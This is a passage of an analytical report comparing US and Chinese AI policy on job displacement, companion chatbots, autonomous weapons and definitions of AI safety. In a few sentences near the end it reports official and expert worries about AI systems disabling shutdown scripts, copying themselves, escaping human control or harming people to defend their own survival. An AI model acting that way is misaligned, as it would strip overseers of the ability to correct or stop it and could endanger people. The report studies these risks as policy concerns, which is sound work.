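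Zhou, a quality supervisor in Hangzhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of language models, which included filtering out illegal content. After language models took over this work, his company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The court ruled that adopting AI did not count as a major change under the law, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

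A Beijing case rests on similar reasoning. L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, reports that an arbitration commission and two courts all found that a mapping company had wrongly dismissed a data collector named Liu. The company had chosen to switch to AI, so the change was foreseeable and within its control. In Guangzhou, judges also considered what an employer had done to keep a graphic designer named Wei. It still employed other kinds of designer, but it had offered Wei no AI training and had negotiated only over severance.

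A court reached the opposite conclusion in an older case. A Shanghai retailer introduced company-wide planning software, which eliminated the post of a data analyst named Gui in 2017. L&E Global reports that the court accepted this as a major change in circumstances.

| Worker | What replaced the job | What the employer offered | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Hangzhou | Language models | A job at 40 percent less pay | Unlawful |
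| Wei, Guangzhou | AI drawing tools | Severance only | Unlawful |
| Liu, Beijing | Automated map-data collection | Not reported | Unlawful |
| Gui, Shanghai | Planning software | An equivalent job managing a store | Lawful |

The job offers may explain some of the difference, since Gui turned down an equivalent job and Zhou turned down a large pay cut. But the courts also reasoned differently about whether new technology counts as a major change, and Chinese courts don't have to follow each other's decisions the way American courts follow precedent. Employers and workers in China therefore can't be certain that dismissing someone because of AI is always illegal.

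In practice, Zhang explains, a company can get around the rulings by giving a reason other than AI for the dismissals. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, the job still exists, so the company can blame the seven dismissals on poor performance or a reorganisation, and the court will mostly check whether it followed the procedure. A company that admits AI was the reason is more likely to lose. Winning may not help a worker much either. Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan, but more than a year later had not found comparable work.

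### When the chatbot is the companion

Framework 2.0 also lists emotional dependence on chatbots as a social effect, and Beijing has gone beyond guidance to regulate it. The CAC and four other bodies issued rules on human-like companion services in April 2026, effective 15 July.

China's AI companion rules cover services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* sets out the main duties. Providers may not indulge users in ways that make them dependent or damage their real relationships, and must suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Children may not have virtual partners or relatives. A provider that detects a suicidal user must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also need a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again if it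 reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

As a result, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the two largest consumer AI apps in China, shut down the personas users had built. Some people lost a chatbot modelled on a dead relative, with about ten days' notice. Many smaller apps kept running, so some of the most attached users may have moved to services with weaker safeguards.

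The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion beyond content control. That seems right, although the draft still includes content control. In the list of prohibited activities that Xinhua reproduces, inciting subversion comes first and inducing emotional dependence fifth. Policy also changed direction, since the AI Plus plan had called for faster development of "companion-type" applications, as 董 and 汪 (2026) note, though the rules still encourage companions for the elderly.

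American states regulate the same products with narrower aims. California and New York focus on preventing suicide, protecting children and telling users that they are talking to a machine. California requires break reminders every three hours, but only for users known to be minors. No American law contains a general ban on making adults dependent on these products. The Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies for information in September 2025, but by the following summer it had not issued a rule or taken enforcement action.

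### Washington offers training and asks for data

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan describes a "worker-first" agenda. It directs the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work, asks statistical agencies to study the effects using data they already collect, and puts money toward retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. It also asks the Treasury to clarify that employers can pay for AI training tax-free. None of these measures would slow a company that wants to automate. The plan presents training both as help for workers and as a way to supply the electricians and technicians that data centres need.

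Federal Reserve officials discuss AI as a problem for employment and inflation. Jerome Powell, then the chair, said in September 2025 that AI was probably part of the reason young graduates were struggling to find work, but not the main one. In February 2026 Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said that if AI makes certain skills obsolete, cutting interest rates may not bring back the jobs that relied on them and could raise inflation instead.

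The available estimates differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | From 2023 to 2033, jobs for software developers rise 17.9 percent and jobs for claims adjusters fall 4.4 percent | Predates the current coding agents |
| New York Fed survey, 2025 | 1 percent of service firms had laid off workers because of AI in six months; 13 percent expected to in the next six | One region, and firms may not admit it |
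| Democratic staff of a Senate committee, 2025 | AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years | Staff asked ChatGPT which jobs AI could do |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private firm, 2026 | Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January to November | Relies on the reasons that employers give |

The last figure, from Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), was 2.6 times as high as a year earlier and made up 21 percent of all the cuts Challenger counted. It is still small for the American labour market, where employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. Challenger counts only announced cuts, so it misses graduates who were never hired. Experts interviewed for Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) expected AI to change people's tasks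 at work more than to cause mass unemployment.

Several members of Congress want better data on how AI affects jobs. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, along with jobs created by AI, positions left unfilled because of it, and workers retrained. Giella reports that three states already require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes. American companies have the same reason as Chinese ones to attribute layoffs to something other than AI.

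Other bills would spend money. Senator Ron Wyden's would extend unemployment benefits from the current standard of up to 26 weeks to 52 when the jobless rate reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Wyden speaks of protecting workers from "financial devastation". Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net. One supporter, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, combines both American arguments, saying the country can't leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*).

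Americans sometimes describe job losses as a threat to public order. Warner has warned that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25 percent and cause unprecedented social disruption. His bill, however, contains a reporting requirement but no policing measures.

### Is economic disruption an American fear?

In 2023 and 2024, Biden's officials worried about displaced workers, while TC260 said little about them. That contrast no longer describes the two central governments. By the end of 2026, Beijing had a five-year plan to track AI's effect on jobs, an official request for caution in labour-intensive industries and a contingency mechanism for mass unemployment. The White House had a research hub and support for retraining.

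Americans discuss AI job losses far more openly than people in China do. Senators introduce bills on the subject, a private firm publishes a monthly count of AI layoffs, and reporters ask the Fed about it. In China, an influencer lost his accounts in 2025 after talking about graduates' poor job prospects. The lack of open debate there is poor evidence that Beijing is unconcerned, because a government that expected no trouble from unemployed graduates would have little reason to stop people from talking about them.

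## How does each government treat autonomous weapons?

The United States doesn't ban autonomous weapons, though the common summary lists them among American fears. It is setting up a military command to bring more of them into service. China has proposed an international ban, but only on a kind of weapon that few armies would want. Both governments want people to keep some control over the use of force, but neither has settled how much.

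### The Pentagon's test

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks in general. The weapon may still steer itself, track the target and time the shot, as long as an operator chose the target.

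Designers of both kinds must make sure the people in charge can still apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon has never formally defined this phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A crew defending a ship against a volley of missiles may have only seconds, so they may exercise most of their judgment in deciding when to switch the system on. This standard does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

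Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice:

1. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. The weapon must be able to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input.
2. Before the weapon enters service, a similar panel checks the test results, the training and a full legal review. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

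A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships, bases or uncrewed vehicles by shooting at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and objected that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

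The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a procedure for approving them. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for its 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The Pentagon treats the weapons' dangers mainly as failures that testing and training can reduce. The directive's definition of failure states that reducing the risk to an acceptable level doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

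The procedure may change, because in mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security suggested clarifying what counts as a specific target group, and gave the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander or the software has chosen the targets.

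Congress may also legislate on autonomous weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Democrats wrote most of the text, and Republicans on the committee accepted it.

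### China's five conditions

Beijing has set out its position mostly in papers for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
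2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situation or target.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed a ban on weapons with all five characteristics. An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous, provided it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the law of war. Each country would decide how to regulate its own acceptable weapons.

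The fourth condition makes China's proposed ban very narrow. The law of war already forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so the ban would apply only to weapons that nobody could lawfully use. Most generals would also avoid weapons that meet the third and fifth conditions, because a weapon that can't be stopped and keeps changing its behaviour endangers the army that launches it.

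### One drone under both definitions

Suppose an operator sends a drone to circle over a stretch of front line for an hour. The drone looks for air-defence radars, picks one and dives at it. Nobody approves the target, but the operator can call the drone back until it hits.

The drone is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition because it selected the target. The recall button makes it "operator-supervised", but it still needs senior review because it is attacking, not defending a ship or base. It does not meet China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, so a treaty using that definition would not ban it. An operator can stop it, it attacks only radars, and it doesn't learn as it flies, so it lacks at least three of the five characteristics the definition requires.

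| Weapon | Under the Pentagon's directive | Under China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that hits a radar the operator selected | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Acceptable if people can suspend it and it is used lawfully |
| Drone that selects a radar itself but can be recalled | Autonomous; two senior reviews | Not banned; probably acceptable |
| The same drone with no radio link, so that nobody can recall it | Autonomous; two senior reviews | Not banned, but not acceptable either |
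| Unstoppable machine that attacks anything and keeps learning | Autonomous; very unlikely to pass a review | Banned |

The third drone fits neither of China's two categories. It isn't acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but the ban wouldn't apply either, because the drone distinguishes between targets and doesn't evolve. This case is realistic because jamming is one of the main reasons to give a drone autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, can find and attack targets where radio control doesn't work.

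A drone can also move from one category to another without any visible change. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, so in practice it was semi-autonomous. An inspector who took the drone apart might not be able to tell whether the army intended to require that approval.

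### Votes, declarations and summits

In February 2023 the State Department launched a legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it commit to measures much like the Pentagon's own, such as senior review of high-consequence uses, realistic testing, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China had not.

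The United States released its declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a separate series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The US and Chinese governments both supported that summit's short call to action, but they have rarely agreed on such a text since.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
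| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | For | Abstained |
| UN General Assembly committee vote, November 2025 | Against | Abstained |
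| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China's record hardly changed over these three years, while the US record changed a lot after Trump returned to office. The UN texts also became more demanding. The first resolution mainly asked for a report on governments' views, whereas the 2025 resolution called for finishing the elements of a possible agreement before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. The 2025 resolution passed with 156 votes, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). At A Coruña, the United States and China were among the 50 of 85 attending countries that did not sign.

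China says it supports a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, calls the CCW the most appropriate forum and stresses consensus and "legitimate military security needs". Because the CCW takes decisions by consensus, China, Russia and the United States can each veto any proposal, so China loses little by supporting talks there.

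At the review conference in Geneva, a majority of governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the two countries weakening the text throughout the week. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, Saturday 21 November, the draft still referred to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and an hour and a half later the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

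Government experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and countries will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Neither JURIST nor Løvold names China among the countries that blocked negotiations, though China may not have needed to block them given the US and Russian objections.

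### What the two militaries are building

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo dated 30 November calls for the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers and keep them supplied, "while winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the memo's two signatories expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers instead.

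An uncrewed weapon isn't necessarily autonomous, and many of these drones will have a pilot on the ground. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. Just Security says it knows of no report to the contrary. Projects under development, including one for armed jet skis, could produce such a weapon. The Pentagon also seems to want to keep the option open. Its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was partly about whether it could use the company's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

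The Pentagon does not always field as many autonomous systems as it announces. Under an earlier programme, Replicator, it promised in August 2023 to field thousands within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers, but it had fielded hundreds by the deadline.

China's programmes are harder to assess because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes little about them. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and armed robot "wolves". In January 2026, state television reported on a test in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones. One person can't examine each of 200 targets in a fast attack, so either the swarm was choosing some of them or somebody had chosen them beforehand. The parade didn't show how targets are chosen, and the television report doesn't prove that the PLA could repeat the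 test's results in a war.

Neither military is waiting for diplomats to reach an agreement. According to Defense One, American intelligence agencies say in their 2026 threat assessment that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and they also warn about autonomy.

### Nuclear weapons and "major military actions"

The two governments have agreed more clearly on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both sides included the point in their accounts of the meeting. American officials had been publicly asking China for such a commitment since at least that May.

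The statement is short and has no means of verification. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the steps before it, such as an AI system that interprets radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles. The Senate committee's draft bill has a similar limit. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The two governments were probably able to agree on the statement because neither had to give up anything it admitted to wanting.

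Conventional weapons are more difficult. In July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute called for pragmatic dialogue on AI in warfare, as reported by Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a result, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways, using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence":

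- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these commitments would apply to the drone over the front line, since choosing a radar to destroy is a military decision. The third would not apply to it as long as a general ordered the offensive in which it took part. Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which could mean anything from approving each strike to watching a screen.

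The Chinese account is even vaguer. In the official Xinhua report, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions. It also presents this statement as Xi's view of what both countries should do, whereas it says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

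| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or only major ones, according to Bessent |
| American source | Official account of the meeting | A television interview with the treasury secretary |
| Chinese account | Includes the same commitment | Human control of AI in general |

Xi and Trump may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, but on the published evidence, the 2026 understanding is much weaker than the 2024 one. Even Bessent's version would probably not require either country to change any of its weapons, because both already claim to keep people involved. The day after the interview, the United States got the weaker text it wanted in Geneva.

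### Does each side regulate only what it doesn't plan to build?

Critics make this charge most often against China. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that the five conditions exclude a wide range of weapons, many of which Beijing is developing, and that China hadn't relaxed them by the end of its 2025 UN sessions. He also worries that China's standard of "appropriate" human involvement makes it hard to say who is responsible if a supervised drone kills civilians. Beijing also discloses very little about how it reviews the legality of new weapons, although Mako thinks other major powers are not much better.

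Chinese delegates have told researchers they don't consider the definition narrow. They expect weapons with no human oversight to become feasible soon, particularly in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. Beijing has long been concerned about American weapons. In 2021 its arms control ambassador, Li Song, said "great powers" in particular should show restraint, and that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported.

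China's model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the weapons before any army had used them widely. Several armies, including the Chinese and American ones, had been working on such lasers, so the protocol made governments give something up. A ban on weapons that meet all five of China's conditions would not, because no government has said that it wants an unstoppable weapon that kills at random. The charge against Beijing is mostly right, though China could easily answer it by banning weapons that meet any two or three of the conditions.

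The charge applies less to the US, because the Pentagon's directive covers the weapons it plans to build and requires more specific checks than anything China has published. American officials can reasonably argue that testing a drone against jamming and decoys protects civilians better than a treaty that nobody can verify. The stronger criticism is that the Pentagon judges its own weapons, can waive the review, and opposes binding rules that other countries could hold it to. Most governments in Geneva also rejected the argument that existing law is enough, because the people who wrote that law weren't thinking of machines that select targets.

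The American case therefore depends on how well the Pentagon tests autonomous weapons. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

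## How deep is the difference, and what explains it?

The two governments have similar views on some dangers, such as leaks of official secrets, but differ widely on others, such as political content. Two research teams have tried to measure the overall gap and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found at least partial agreement on almost every risk it examined. The other concluded that Washington and Beijing use the word "safety" for different things, so they agree mostly in wording.

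Both studies have serious weaknesses. Together with the documents themselves, they suggest that the two governments largely agree on what advanced AI might do and disagree more about what a company must show before it can launch a product.

### Eight risks in 44 documents

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Saad Siddiqui and seven colleagues (2025) read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line in the original languages. They picked out 430 passages and labelled each with the risks and remedies it covered. Two of them then separately judged how well the Chinese and American passages matched on each topic, and discussed any disagreements.

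| Overlap | What the grade means | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material agrees | Users who lack information about a system; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Some agreement, with key differences | Poor robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Mostly different understandings or emphasis | Privacy |

Reliability here means that a system works as it should in normal conditions, and robustness means that it keeps working in unusual ones or under attack.

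Calling the difference "moderate" can obscure how differently the two sides treat specific risks. American AI companies treat persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds, as a dangerous capability. The Chinese documents hardly mention it in those terms, although China has long regulated services that can mobilise the public. Both sides worry about chemical weapons, but a Chinese benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content.

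Agreement was weaker on remedies. The overlap was strong on only two measures, using AI to improve safety and bringing interested parties together for discussion, and neither commits a government to much. The overlap was weak on risk assessments, information disclosure, legal liability and several other measures.

The agreement found on risks depends partly on which categories Siddiqui and colleagues compared. They adapted the categories from an archive at Georgetown University and added one for dangerous capabilities. None of the eight covers political content, social order or unemployment, so the first class of risks in China's chatbot standard couldn't count as a disagreement. A ninth category for incitement against the state would almost certainly have led to a second "weak" rating.

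The sources are also lopsided, since companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones. The study therefore largely compares the US government with a mixture of Chinese officials and businesses. Many of the American passages come from Biden's 2023 order. The paper acknowledges that Trump revoked the order before publication. The team gathered its documents in April 2024, before any version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework existed.

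The researchers did not calculate an inter-coder agreement statistic, which measures how often people who independently label the same text agree, after correcting for chance. A different team might have rated some "moderate" risks as "weak", or the reverse.

### Which words appear near "safety"

Guo and Zhang left the judging to software. They took official texts from 2023 to 2025 and slid a window 15 words long through them, counting which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair of terms by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

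NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means two terms appear together in a window as often as expected by chance. The score is 1 if they only appear together and −1 if they never appear together.

The closest neighbour of "safety" in the American texts was "robustness" (0.383), while that of *anquan* in the Chinese texts was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that Washington governs AI as an engineering system and Beijing governs it as part of the system that maintains social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the two states regulate different things under the same name, and argue that technical adjustments alone can't reconcile the two systems.

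Their published tables allow a check. They give 280 windows for "safety", 15 for "robustness" and 14 that contain both. (The column headings seem to have slipped, but the scores fit this reading.) The total number of windows, N, isn't stated, but it can be worked out from the score:

1. The top of the formula becomes ln(N/300), because 280 × 15 / 14 = 300.
2. The bottom becomes ln(N/14).
3. For the ratio to equal 0.383, N must be about 2,010.

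If the window moves one word at a time, a word that appears once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and the runner-up, "reliability", each have 15 windows, so each probably occurred once in the American texts. A single list of good qualities in one document could have produced both results that support the American half of the argument.

A total of 2,010 is also surprisingly low, since Biden's order alone, one of the texts Guo and Zhang name, runs to nearly 20,000 words. Their appendix may explain why. It lists 49 American terms that together occur 1,934 times, so the software apparently discarded almost all other words before counting. If so, two terms in the same "15-word" window might be several sentences apart in the original.

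The Chinese result rests on slightly more evidence. The same calculation gives about 6,200 windows. "Stability" appears in 135 of them, which suggests that the word occurs about nine times, and 128 of the 135 also contain *anquan*. But the words for testing (0.226) and for people's rights and interests (0.225) score almost as high as "stability", so the table would also support a less political reading of *anquan*.

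*Anquan* appears in 95 percent of the Chinese windows with "stability", slightly more than the 93 percent of American windows with "robustness" that contain "safety". The American score of 0.383 is higher than the Chinese score of 0.242, but this doesn't show that the American link is tighter. The formula gives lower scores to pairs with a very common word, because that word often appears near others by chance, and *anquan* appears in 37 percent of all the Chinese windows, while "safety" appears in 14 percent of the American ones. Even if every window with "stability" had contained *anquan*, the score would have reached only 0.26.

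Guo and Zhang also ranked terms by how well connected they are to other well-connected terms. "Education", "employment" and "finance" ranked highest in the American network, although "finance" occurs only six times. In the Chinese network, words for generated content and its labelling ranked highest. These are the key words of the 2025 labelling rules, so one regulation may account for much of the Chinese result.

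### Can both studies be right?

The two studies' findings differ partly because they ask different questions. Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether both countries mention a danger, while Guo and Zhang asked what else the texts discuss near it. A Chinese and an American official could both write that AI must be safe from misuse, even if the Chinese official has seditious leaflets in mind and the American has nerve agents in mind.

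The studies conflict over robustness, which includes a system's ability to withstand attack. Guo and Zhang treat it as central to the American idea of safety, but Siddiqui and colleagues also found it in Chinese industry documents, including a 2023 white paper from Alibaba.

"Different objects" describes the binding rules fairly well. A Chinese chatbot company must account for what its service writes, while a Californian developer must account for what its model could help someone do. The phrase describes the guidance poorly, because when TC260 writes about models that disable a shutdown script, it is addressing the same risk as an American safety researcher. The claim that technical adjustment can't help also seems too strong, because China and California ended up with similar labels for AI-generated content.

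A third study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), collected public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders. Some people in both countries feared an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and systems that escape human control. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best not to discover uranium and radium. Representative Don Beyer said Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. The study doesn't show how typical these views are in either country.

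Fang Binxing, a Chinese computer scientist often described as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, warned in 2020 that AI systems defending their own survival might not hesitate to harm people. The same person can evidently worry about both political content and runaway machines.

But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find some. They say that their selection was subjective and that they did not try to describe how likely people thought such risks were. Most of the Chinese statements about catastrophe came from scholars, whereas several of the American ones came from members of Congress.

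### Regime security and the charge of censorship

The most obvious explanation for Beijing's priorities is that the Communist Party wants to stay in power. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) holds that China classifies AI risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. That describes the CAC's binding rules well, but it doesn't fit Framework 2.0, which grades risks by the system's intelligence, use and scale.

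Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues, more harshly, that Western observers mistake a programme of political control for AI safety. He criticises, among others, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville points out that one published list of catastrophic AI risks includes authoritarian governments that use AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion, so on this view a chatbot that passes China's political test is part of the danger.

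The counterargument is that the meaning of *anquan* has widened. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment accepted that Party leaders' calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI had long seemed, from context, to be about national security and sovereign control. But it said the first hint of specific worries about frontier AI in Chinese policy appeared in September 2021, in a set of ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry published. Zhang and colleagues report that another research project has more recently found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations increasingly resemble American ones.

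Colville is right that censorship concerns decide whether a product may launch in China. But the Chinese government also publishes warnings about biological weapons and AI that copies itself, which it would have little reason to do if it cared only about censorship.

Regime security also doesn't explain the timing well. The Party wanted to stay in power just as much in 2023 as in 2026, but its documents contained little about unemployment until 2025. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise in concern over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party now also worries that people are worried. That concern is plainly about stability, but fear for the regime can't by itself explain why it appeared when it did.

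*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) suggests that Chinese regulators may have become a little less strict about chatbots because a forbidden answer about Tiananmen, for example, reaches only one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

### Tighter when confident, looser when behind

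Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing's approach shifts with how strong it thinks Chinese AI is and how well the economy is doing. Leaders tighten control when they feel strong and let companies grow when they feel vulnerable.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth around 6.5 percent | Heavy investment and few rules |
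| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 8.4 percent growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | About 3 percent growth in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer chatbot rules |
| From early 2025 | Restored by DeepSeek | Weak | Signs of tighter control, alongside a drive to adopt AI |

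The best evidence is the revision of China's 2023 chatbot rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's April draft required all training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars held meetings and published objections, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version in July included many of the suggested changes.

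Zhang Linghan, the law professor who later explained the labelling rules, used a phrase common in Party circles, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," in the title of an analysis of this change. American companies make much the same argument against regulation.

It is hard to say whether the theory has held up since 2025, because its two conditions now favor opposite policies. Singer and Sheehan say this is the first time that has happened since 2017. Beijing has since regulated companion chatbots while pushing for much wider use of AI. That combination fits the theory, but when the conditions conflict, almost any policy would.

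Leaders' confidence is also hard to observe. In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the US, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Two months later, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) counted seven Chinese models among the world's 28 smartest and found the tone of the new Five-Year Plan "remarkably subdued". Someone could cite the seven models to argue that Beijing felt strong in early 2026, or the executives to argue the opposite.

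The cycle explains how strictly Beijing regulates AI better than it explains which dangers Beijing names. In 2024, in the middle of the looser period, TC260 published its first list of AI risks, which included loss of control. The pattern also doesn't hold in the United States, where the Trump administration cut back safeguards in 2025 while American companies were ahead.

### Does "national security" mean deregulation?

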